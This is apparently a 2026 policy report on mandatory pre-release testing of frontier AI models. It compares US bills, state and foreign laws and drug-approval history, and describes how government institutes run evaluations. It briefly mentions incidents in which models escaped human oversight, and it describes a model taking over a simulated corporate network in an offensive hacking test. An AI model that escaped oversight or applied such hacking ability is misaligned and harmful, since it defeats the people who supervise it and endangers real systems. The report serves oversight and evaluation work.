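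Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He said he shared the concern about safety but thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He also wanted federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state rules, cited the race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or without support from both parties. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for enormous stock market listings would really choose safety over shareholders' profits.

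The same day, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed that each company would be responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When a reporter asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump said it was because "they're outstanding people".

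Warner's failure is little evidence of how many senators would have supported his bill, because nobody counted votes. He said on the floor that he hadn't spoken to any member of either party who thought Congress could stand still. But it is much easier for members to agree that Congress should do something than to agree on a testing board.

### After the November elections

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. None of the three federal bills that Hashim and colleagues described on 4 December would override stronger state laws. The September version of the FRONTIER bill, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's new version would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

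Only the SAFE AI bill has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, so the voluntary arrangements would stay in place for some time even after a quick vote. According to Stan, the six companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

### Outside evaluation in state laws

State legislators have argued over the narrower question of whether to require third-party assessors. A July 2025 version of California's S.B. 53 would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed that requirement in September, shortly before the final votes. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed the bill, while Anthropic endorsed it after Wiener removed the audits. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier Wiener bill that also required audits, so Wiener had reason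 to send him a less demanding one.

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit requirement before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated further changes that brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, made the act's sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target when he ran for Congress. The campaign shows how much some investors disliked the act, but it came too late to explain why the act lost its audit requirement.

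Illinois kept a clause on outside evaluation in S.B. 315. Its legislators were dealing with the same companies and the same federal hostility to state AI laws, so neither the companies nor the federal hostility makes such a clause impossible.

California has also moved back towards outside checks. In September 2026 Newsom signed S.B. 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators, and A.B. 1405, which sets up one for registering auditors. Another law he signed that month requires outside child safety audits for companion chatbots. California's politicians evidently don't object to compulsory audits in principle, but they found them easier to impose to protect children than to prevent a future catastrophe.

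### Choices outside the United States

Governments elsewhere have also split between legal duties and softer approaches.

| Government | Main choice | Position |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers must evaluate their most capable general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025; the AI Act set August 2026 for the start of enforcement |
| South Korea | Safety duties for models above a compute threshold | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
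| China | Security assessments and registration for many public AI services | In force since August 2023 |
| Japan | Guidance and a national plan, without penalties | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary testing, with a promise of legislation | No government bill by the end of 2025 |

Japan's law, which parliament passed in May 2025, requires the government to promote AI, issue guidance and look into cases where AI has violated people's rights. Companies are supposed to cooperate but face no fines under the law if they don't. A government panel had advised in February that Japan should rely mainly on existing laws and voluntary action. Ministers also worried that the country was falling behind in developing and using AI. The governing coalition had no majority in the lower house, so it needed opposition votes to pass even this light law.

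In July 2024, just after Labour won a very large majority, the British government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. Its AI Security Institute was already testing models with the developers' agreement. The government still didn't publish a bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

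### Which explanations fit

Shocks explain the timing of the American decisions better than anything else. The White House had dismissed safety work but began planning tests within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and the accord followed the incidents of September. Solender notes that Congress also tends to cooperate across party lines after crises, citing the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022. But both of the 2026 shocks led to voluntary measures, so a shock can put testing on the agenda without making it compulsory. The European Union and South Korea passed their laws before either shock.

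A lack of votes explains governments' choices less well than it first appears to. Most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate, so a minority can block them. But the British government had the votes it needed and did nothing, and Japan's government passed a law without a majority of its own. In Washington, the leaders who decide what comes to a vote mattered at least as much as the number of supporters.

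The conflict between federal and state law helps explain the stalemate in the Senate. Cruz wanted a single federal standard, and Cantwell would not give up state laws for a weak federal one. This dispute can block a bill even when both sides accept some kind of testing. It can't explain the cancelled order of 21 May, which drew objections about licensing, speed and China.

Trump, Johnson and Cruz express fear of losing to China in almost every statement. But that fear was just as strong on 21 May, when Trump refused one order, as on 2 June, when he signed a very similar one, so it can't by itself explain the change. It probably helped to shorten the access period and keep the scheme voluntary. China itself requires security assessments for many AI services before launch, so some kind of check before release is compatible with competing in AI, although China's assessments deal largely with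 political content.

The industry had no single position that governments could give in to. Sacks and Zuckerberg worked against the May order, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed its successor. Musk's xAI had agreed to voluntary testing by CAISI only 16 days before he spoke to Trump. The companies could agree on testing that they controlled or could leave, as they could under both the June order and the accord. A few people's access to the president also mattered more than the industry's average opinion.

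A lack of testers is a real difficulty, but it matters more to how a government designs a mandate than to whether it should have one. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, CAISI would be examining about six models at once under a 90-day window and about two under a 30-day window. A government can also leave the testing to independent organisations, as the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would. Britain imposed no duty on developers even though it had a well-funded testing institute.

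The remaining explanation is genuine uncertainty about the risk. It fits Japan reasonably well, since the government asked a panel for advice and then followed it. It fits the Republican leadership badly, because Johnson said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and someone who believes that has little use for a study. Cruz is harder to classify because he said he took the warnings seriously and still wanted more time.

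### The charge that a study is a way to delay

People who want binding rules often suspect that governments commission studies to avoid regulating. Casper and colleagues' examples, from tobacco to climate change, show that this suspicion can be justified. In the American debate of 2026, however, opponents of regulation postponed it without commissioning a study. Johnson promised on 29 September that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate", but he didn't name a body to do this or set a date for its conclusions. The British government also let its bill slip without using a commission to justify the delay. In Japan, by contrast, parliament passed a law about four months after the panel reported.

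Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that a government without a process will improvise one after a serious attack, under great political pressure, and will probably go too far. If they are right, even people who dislike regulation have a reason to want governments to prepare early, which could mean a voluntary test or a study with a deadline.

Defenders of studies reply that legislators need time to agree, and that a law with support from both parties is more likely to last. Cruz made a version of this argument, saying AI legislation "needs to involve both sides". The Republican senator Thom Tillis wanted to bring the industry together first to work out which rules it could accept, some of which Congress could later put into law.

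The House of Representatives offers some evidence for the reply. Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu led its bipartisan AI task force in 2024, and each later sponsored a safety bill with a member of the other party. House leaders may have chosen them because they were already interested in working together, so the task force may not be the only cause. Lieu seems to think Congress can study AI and legislate at the same time. In September 2026 he was promoting his bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models while privately asking Democratic leaders for a bipartisan select committee on AI.

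## Drafting a testing requirement

A testing requirement must specify which models it covers, who tests them, what access the tester gets and for how long, what counts as failing, and what happens if a model fails. It also needs a rule for what happens if the tester runs out of time, which some American bills lack.

### The American designs

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is the only federal scheme in operation. It directs agencies to design a framework that developers may join.

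Senator Mark Warner has written two bills that would make government access to new AI models compulsory. S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), known as the Secure AI Act, would give access to the National Security Agency (NSA). His AI Safety Board bill, which Cruz blocked in September, would give access to a board in the Commerce Department.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private verification organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill has several versions, and the terms below come from the July 2026 text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

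Illinois's S.B. 315 is the only one of the six to have passed a legislature. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Illinois bill also requires outside evaluation.

| Measure | Who tests | Time before release | What release depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nothing, since taking part is voluntary |
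| Secure AI Act (S.5061) | NSA | At least 21 days | Giving access and registering the model |
| AI Safety Board bill | Commerce Department board | 45 days | Giving access |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Licensed private verifiers | No set period; reports at least every six months | Publishing a report, unless Commerce suspends the model |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | No set period | Compliance with the testing programme |
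| Illinois S.B. 315 | Outside evaluators | No government access period | No official approval |

The differences partly reflect what the drafters were worried about. The order came out of alarm over Mythos, so its tests measure hacking ability. The White House also wanted the companies' cooperation. Warner is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, which may explain why he turned to an intelligence agency. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers examine how a whole company manages risk, so they report on a schedule instead of before each launch.

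### Which models the duty covers

The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill both start with a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act also counts compute that the developer uses to modify the model after the original training run. Without that rule, a developer could stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages.

A fixed computing threshold goes out of date. Harmless models will cross it as computing gets cheaper, while better training methods may let dangerous models stay below it. The FRONTIER Act deals only with the first problem, because it lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it.

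The Act then sorts developers by size. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report on each new model. A developer with more than $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire a yearly auditor. Only a developer with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years must retain a licensed verifier.

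Size tiers spare small companies an expensive process, and the largest developers usually have the most capable models. But a company falls in the top tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending thresholds. A start-up that had spent $12bn on AI and earned $1bn would escape verification, however dangerous its model was. Using the spending threshold alone would cover such a company.

The Secure AI Act defines the models it covers by what they can do. It covers any model, or combination of models, that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. This definition can catch a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. The modification clause is very broad, though, and could cover a model that is harmless until a customer retrains it.

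The bill could also require developers to give the NSA access before anyone has settled which models the law covers. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would work out which capabilities count. It must be set up within 90 days and meet within 120, but the bill sets no deadline for it to finish the evaluation process. The duty to give access, in the same section, has no delayed start. The executive order partly addresses this problem by letting developers ask the government whether a model still in development counts.

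A drafter can combine the two approaches by requiring a quick screening test for any model above a compute threshold, and a full evaluation if the result is worrying. The law would also need to include a power to require testing of a smaller model when there is evidence that it is dangerous.

### Who tests

The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it may have reasons to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret. Its expertise is also poorly suited to some of what the Secure AI Act covers, such as threats to public health. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers, but a new programme there would still have to recruit people who know how to test AI.

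A board can bring in more kinds of knowledge. Warner's Risk Board would include members chosen by five federal officials, along with outside experts, some affiliated with AI developers. Members would have to disclose their financial and employment ties and stay out of decisions that would directly benefit their employers. Under the bill, the board would define dangerous capabilities, while the NSA would have the access and do most of the testing.

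Private verifiers can expand faster than a government agency and may pay better salaries, but the developer chooses which one to hire. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this weakness. A verifier applying for a licence must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The verifier must send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for a softer version first. The department can also order an extra assessment at any time.

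A verifier can lose its licence if a model it has approved turns out to be inadequately controlled, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. However, the Act protects them from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

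The Act bars large developers from making an annual auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. This useful safeguard belongs in the rules for licensed verifiers, but the Act has no equivalent ban for them and leaves their conflicts of interest to regulations.

The requirement also depends on there being licensed verifiers. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a developer would have up to a year to comply after the department licensed the first verifier with room for a new client. If the department was slow to issue licences or no applicant qualified, the duty would begin late or not at all. A drafter could add a date after which a government agency does the verification instead.

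In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, urged Senate leaders to have the government set the safety standards and independent evaluators examine the models. This division answers the objection that private verifiers would be making public policy, but it requires a government that can write the standards.

### What access the tester gets

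Under the Secure AI Act, a developer would have to provide the model's weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA could then test the model on its own computers, where the developer could not watch, and could retrain it to see what a thief might make it do. A tester who reaches the model only through the developer's interface can't retrain it this way, and the developer can see every request.

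The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to provide code, training data and details of the model's architecture on request, according to LegisLetter. Training data can show whether the model had already seen the test questions, which would make its score unreliable.

Deep access to models creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract malicious actors. If a model is dangerous because it can help hackers, its theft could lead to the harm the test is meant to prevent. The executive order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider threats, but the Secure AI Act's access clause lists no such protections.

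The Act would also open an NSA test-bed to outside researchers and to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Before criminals had a new model, a power company could check whether the model could break into its systems. Because this access would let more people use an unreleased model, the bill requires the NSA to provide it in a secure environment.

A tester can also work on the developer's premises. Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act could demand unredacted records and interview staff, and the developer could impose reasonable security rules. The verifier must describe in its report any important limit on what it could see. Requiring this disclosure would add almost no burden and would improve any of the other designs.

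The law also has to ensure that the tested model is the one the public gets. Developers keep adjusting a model's training and safeguards until shortly before launch, and often afterwards. The Secure AI Act doesn't define when an update counts as a new model. The FRONTIER Act requires a new report after a "substantial modification", such as releasing the weights or adding a feature that changes the risk. It leaves the exact criteria to regulations.

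### How long before release

The 30 days in the executive order are hard to compare with the 21 days in the Secure AI Act, because the first is a maximum and the second is a minimum. A developer that offers only three days of access is still within the order's terms.

The periods also end at different points. The White House order's period ends on the day the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may come well before the public can use it. The Secure AI Act's period ends on the day a provider introduces the model into commerce, but the act doesn't specify whether an early trial with a few paying customers would count.

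A longer period lets testers run experiments with people, such as measuring whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. It also gives software companies time to repair flaws the model has found. But the developer loses sales while it waits, and a tester with many models at once may do little with the extra time. At the rate of six releases in three months mentioned earlier, testers would be examining about three models at any moment with a 45-day period, and one or two with a 21-day period.

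None of these waiting periods applies while only the developer's staff are using the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies also asked for evaluation before internal deployment, citing recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. But it is hard to decide when internal deployment begins. Researchers constantly try out half-trained models, and a three-week wait before each trial would stop ordinary work.

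Regular reporting suits a developer's internal use of its models better than a waiting period does. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would examine internal use as part of their continuing work, and large developers would normally send the Commerce Department a summary of its risks every three months. A drafter who also wants a waiting period could tie it to a clear event, such as giving a model the ability to change the company's own code without approval.

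### What counts as failing

Warner's Secure AI Act doesn't define a failing result. The executive order's classified benchmark determines which models the scheme covers, but the order sets no level of danger at which a model should not be released. This omission would be a serious fault in a law that stopped releases, but it is easy to defend when the tester has no power to block them.

China uses numerical pass marks. Under a February 2024 technical standard, a company tests a generative AI service with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Companies know what they have to achieve, and the limit on refusals discourages them from making a service useless in order to pass. But the questions are mostly about content, so a high score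 is weak evidence of whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

Under the FRONTIER Act, risk controls are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1bn of damage in one incident. This comparison accounts for both the probability and the size of the harm.

A hypothetical example shows how hard this would be to apply. Suppose a model will bring $50bn of benefits and could cause a disaster costing $10tn. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the expected harm is $1bn and the model passes, but if the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is $100bn and it fails. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree by that much, because there is no record of such disasters to count. The developer would have an incentive to hire the one with the lower estimate.

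Senate negotiators considered a different kind of legal standard, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Courts have long experience judging what is reasonable, and the standard rises as industry practice improves. But it offers limited help to an official who must decide quickly, because what counts as reasonable may become clear only after a lawsuit.

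The most workable standard for a release decision is probably a list of specific capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. For example, the developer of a model that can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems would have to show that outside testers failed to get past the model's safeguards within a set number of hours. People will still argue about the number of hours, but a tester can observe whether the safeguards held for that long.

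Drafters must also decide how much of the standard to publish. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained about opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). The voluntary framework was still secret in October (Gold, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models on them. Hiding the threshold is much harder to justify, since a company can't aim for a threshold it has never seen.

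### What follows from a failure

Advice is the mildest consequence of a test. Under the Secure AI Act, the NSA would share security guidance, and the developer could ignore it. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" and notes that the bill has no procedure for resolving disagreements over test results. Advice can still influence a company that doesn't want to explain later why it ignored a written warning, though less so if the warning was classified.

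The bill's penalty for failing to give access starts at $100,000 a day, with no upper limit. A company that only just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would take in about $4.6m a day, so the minimum fine would be roughly 2% of its revenue. The Hawley-Blumenthal minimum of $1m a day would be about 22%. A company that expected a new model to bring in many millions a day might choose to pay the smaller fine rather than give access.

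The Secure AI Act gives a developer seven days to correct a violation, by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access, before the attorney general acts. A company that has published the model's weights could not use this clause. The bill also counts the days on which a model "controlled by" the offender is available, and a court might find that nobody controls published weights. A drafter should write a separate penalty for models whose weights have been published.

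Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer has 14 days after receiving a verifier's report to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. By day 30, the developer must send the government a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the verifier later learns that a finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days.

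Breaking these rules can cost up to $1m per violation per day. But the rules require only a reply, so a company that truthfully wrote that it would make none of the corrections would have met the deadline. The Act leaves the question of when a correction is compulsory to later regulations, although that may be the most important decision in the scheme.

The Act's emergency power is much stronger. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. Violating the order can cost up to $10m a day, and a wilful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, explains that the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

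Developers would get some protection in return, because this section would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it apparently did with Anthropic's models in June. A company that fears improvised orders might accept a formal blocking power for this reason alone.

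The Biometric Update article *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as forcing developers to submit their models for government testing before release. Developers that did not comply with the programme could not legally deploy their models. A developer would comply by taking part and supplying what the department requests, not by passing a test, so it could in principle release a model with alarming results. In practice, the department could delay a release by continuing to ask for material, so the bill might restrict releases without stating what standard a model must meet.

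### When the tester runs out of time

A testing requirement with a deadline needs to specify whether the developer may release the model or must keep waiting if the tester has not finished in time. King & Spalding point out that the Secure AI Act does not specify what happens if testing is unfinished after 21 days. The developer could probably go ahead, since the bill requires it only to give access on time.

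If a developer gave access late, the bill would calculate its fine by the number of days the model was available without the NSA's guidance. The bill sets no deadline for that guidance, so the developer would owe more the longer the NSA took. Ending the fine once the NSA had held the model for 21 days would solve this problem.

The FRONTIER Act puts the time pressure on the government. A provisional suspension lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. If both use all the time allowed, the decision comes on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order. If the secretary hasn't issued one by day 45, the suspension ends and can't be repeated on the same facts. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.

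American drug law has at different times allowed and blocked the sale of a new drug when officials didn't act on the company's application. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required companies to apply to the government with evidence that a new drug was safe. The company could sell the drug after 60 days unless officials objected or extended the period, to as long as 180 days.

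The best-known test of this system came in September 1960, when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the safety evidence was inadequate. She repeatedly judged the application incomplete, and each resubmission restarted the 60-day review period. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

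The 1938 system kept thalidomide off the American market, but this depended on one persistent reviewer, Kelsey, and her power to restart the review period. The system also had a large gap that let the company supply the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors, for what it called clinical trials, while Kelsey was reviewing the application. The order's early release to trusted partners could create a similar gap if those partners were numerous and poorly supervised.

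In 1962, Congress amended the law to require a company to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to get FDA approval before selling it. The agency still had a 180-day deadline, but a drug could no longer be sold just because the agency missed it.

The stricter approval requirement had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half after the amendments. Other researchers replied that the decline had begun earlier and had also happened in other countries, so the law was probably responsible for only part of it. Reviews became so slow that in 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to targets for how quickly it would decide.

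The Secure AI Act is weaker than the 1938 law because the NSA could not stop a release even if it objected in time. A law that let a tester block a release by objecting within 21 days would match the 1938 model. The MONITOR Act's licensing resembles the 1962 system. Any such law would need the money and staff that the FDA lacked for 30 years.

A drafter can also base the default, meaning what happens if the tester misses its deadline, on how easily the developer could reverse the release. Release could go ahead if the model stays on the developer's computers, while a developer publishing the weights could have to wait for an answer. Both rules need a way to pause the deadline when the developer delivers files late or changes the model during the test. The tester might also get one extension of, say, 15 days if it names the danger it has found and a senior official signs the request. Without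 such limits, cautious testers would extend every review.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about who should make the final decision on a release. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 includes an evaluator that cannot block a release, while Anthropic has proposed aviation-style testing in which the government can block one.

OpenAI's approach avoids giving officials power over a product when nobody agrees on what a failing result is. It also leaves the company in control of its launch dates, which matters because OpenAI releases new models often and each week of delay could send customers to a rival. An evaluator that can't block a release would give OpenAI some of the credibility of outside testing at little commercial risk.

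In American aviation, a manufacturer must obtain a certificate for a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and the government can ground an aircraft that turns out to be unsafe. The comparison supports Anthropic's view that a company should not be the final judge of its own product. But aviation regulators have numerical standards. For large airliners, engineers should expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI has no comparable figure or body of accident data. Aviation regulators also delegate much of the checking to the manufacturers' own employees, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

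Anthropic has commercial reasons to support mandatory testing before release. It sells itself as a careful developer, and a compulsory process would impose the same delays on its less careful competitors. Large companies can also absorb the cost of testing more easily than small ones. The June export controls gave Anthropic further reason to want written rules. But it was in a legal dispute with the administration that would initially have administered the requirement. A company thinking only of its short-term interest might have hesitated to propose giving that government more power.

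Leading AI companies have also suggested a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to King & Spalding. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. It can fine its members or expel them from the business, so this kind of self-regulation can be effective. The effectiveness of an AI equivalent would depend largely on whether it could keep a model off the market and how many of its directors came from the companies it supervised.

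### Duties in force abroad

The European Union leaves most testing to the developer but gives officials strong powers afterwards. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate other models as posing a systemic risk, and can raise or lower the threshold.

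Article 55 of the Act requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They don't have to wait for approval, but the Commission can carry out its own evaluation, demand access to the model and its source code, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher.

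This arrangement needs fewer government testers than a check before every release, and a fine based on revenue grows with the company. But an order to withdraw a model comes too late once the weights are public.

China comes closest to requiring a check before release. Article 17 of its 2023 measures on generative AI requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, companies complete both before opening such a service to the public. The measures don't apply to research or internal use if the company offers no service to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese company could keep using a dangerous model internally without going through this process.

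South Korea's AI Basic Act imposes a much weaker duty. Under Article 32, developers whose systems exceed a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as in the FRONTIER Act, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also monitor safety incidents and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000.

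## Carrying out the tests and reading the results

A law can give testers access to a model for three or four weeks, but what they learn depends on their skill, budget and the questions they ask. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have published much of the first-hand evidence on how governments do this work. AISI studied more than 30 systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations isn't directly comparable, because one model can go through several.

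### Getting the model

Both institutes test American companies' unreleased models by agreement. CAISI has renegotiated its older agreements to fit the Trump administration's directives, and the agreements allow testing before and after release, according to NIST. A standing agreement saves time because the lawyers have already settled confidentiality and security by the time a new model arrives.

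Testers can download a model's weights if its developer has published them. On NIST's list of CAISI's publications, every evaluation of a named model since June 2025 concerns a Chinese developer. In late 2024, by contrast, CAISI's predecessor and AISI jointly published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The public now knows much more about what CAISI finds in Chinese models than about what it finds in unreleased American ones.

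### Choosing the risks and the tasks

The tester next decides which dangers to look for, and a good result is reassuring only about those. CAISI concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical dangers. AISI tests for these too, and also tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers, whether users can get round its safeguards, and how it affects people's opinions and emotions.

Each danger needs its own kind of task. Hacking tests often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". For biology, AISI sets written questions and asks models to write laboratory instructions, which it scores on a ten-point scale.

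AISI also runs uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who don't. In one, non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions for a virology task, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These studies come closest to measuring the marginal risk that sceptics such as Martin Casado want governments to understand, but they need volunteers, supervision and time. American guidance on uplift studies is still a draft, and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

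Testers should choose their tasks before they see any results, as CAISI did when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. DeepSeek, the model's Chinese developer, had reported that it competed with leading American models on a range of benchmarks. CAISI found that the model did worse on several tests that DeepSeek's report did not include, among them one in software engineering and one in hacking. The report could have been accurate and still flattered the model because it lacked these tests.

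### Drawing out what the model can do

Testers then have to get the best performance from the model that a determined user could, which specialists call elicitation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a demanding example from April 2026. The institute had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours.

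The testers gave Mythos access to the network and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Models performed much better with larger token budgets. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The institute also estimated the longest hacking tasks, measured by how long they would take a human, that a model could complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task to around four hours with 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly two hours to 14.

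Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small token budget cuts off the hardest tasks first. A government that tested a model only at the lower budget might conclude that it could do at most a morning's worth of hacking, when it could do nearly two days' worth.

More tokens don't always raise a model's score. On a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. A sensible procedure is to keep raising the token budget until the score stops rising, and to report the score at each budget. If the money runs out first, the testers should say that the model may be more capable than its score indicates.

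### What the tester can afford

CAISI has $10m a year for testing, guidelines and international work. If it spent all of that on testing, and developers kept releasing six models every three months, it would have about $417,000 for each model. That is less than a hundredth of the $50m per release assumed in the earlier worked example.

Suppose tokens cost $10 per million, an invented price. AISI's analysis covered 78 capture-the-flag tasks. Running each one five times with a limit of 50 million tokens could cost up to $195,000, almost half of the money for that model, before staff costs. Many attempts would stop well short of the limit, and the developer might provide the tokens free. But AISI expects a task that takes a person a week to need billions of tokens, so testing will cost more as models improve. The British institute has a much larger budget and is better able to pay.

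Experienced staff are harder to replace than computing time. CAISI's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to ABC News. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. For a centre this small, losing three senior people could matter more than losing a week of access.

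Published evaluations rarely include how many staff days they took, which makes it hard to base the length of an access period on evidence. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, 31 days after the model's release. The 30 days that the executive order allows would be just about enough for a similar assessment if CAISI started at once and no other model arrived in the same month.

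### Reading the scores

A score is hard to interpret without a comparison. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% on AISI's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. A model that scored 55% would look mediocre to someone who didn't know this.

CAISI also compares models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, NIST (2026) used a scale on which an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half the tasks, a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one and solve about 91%.

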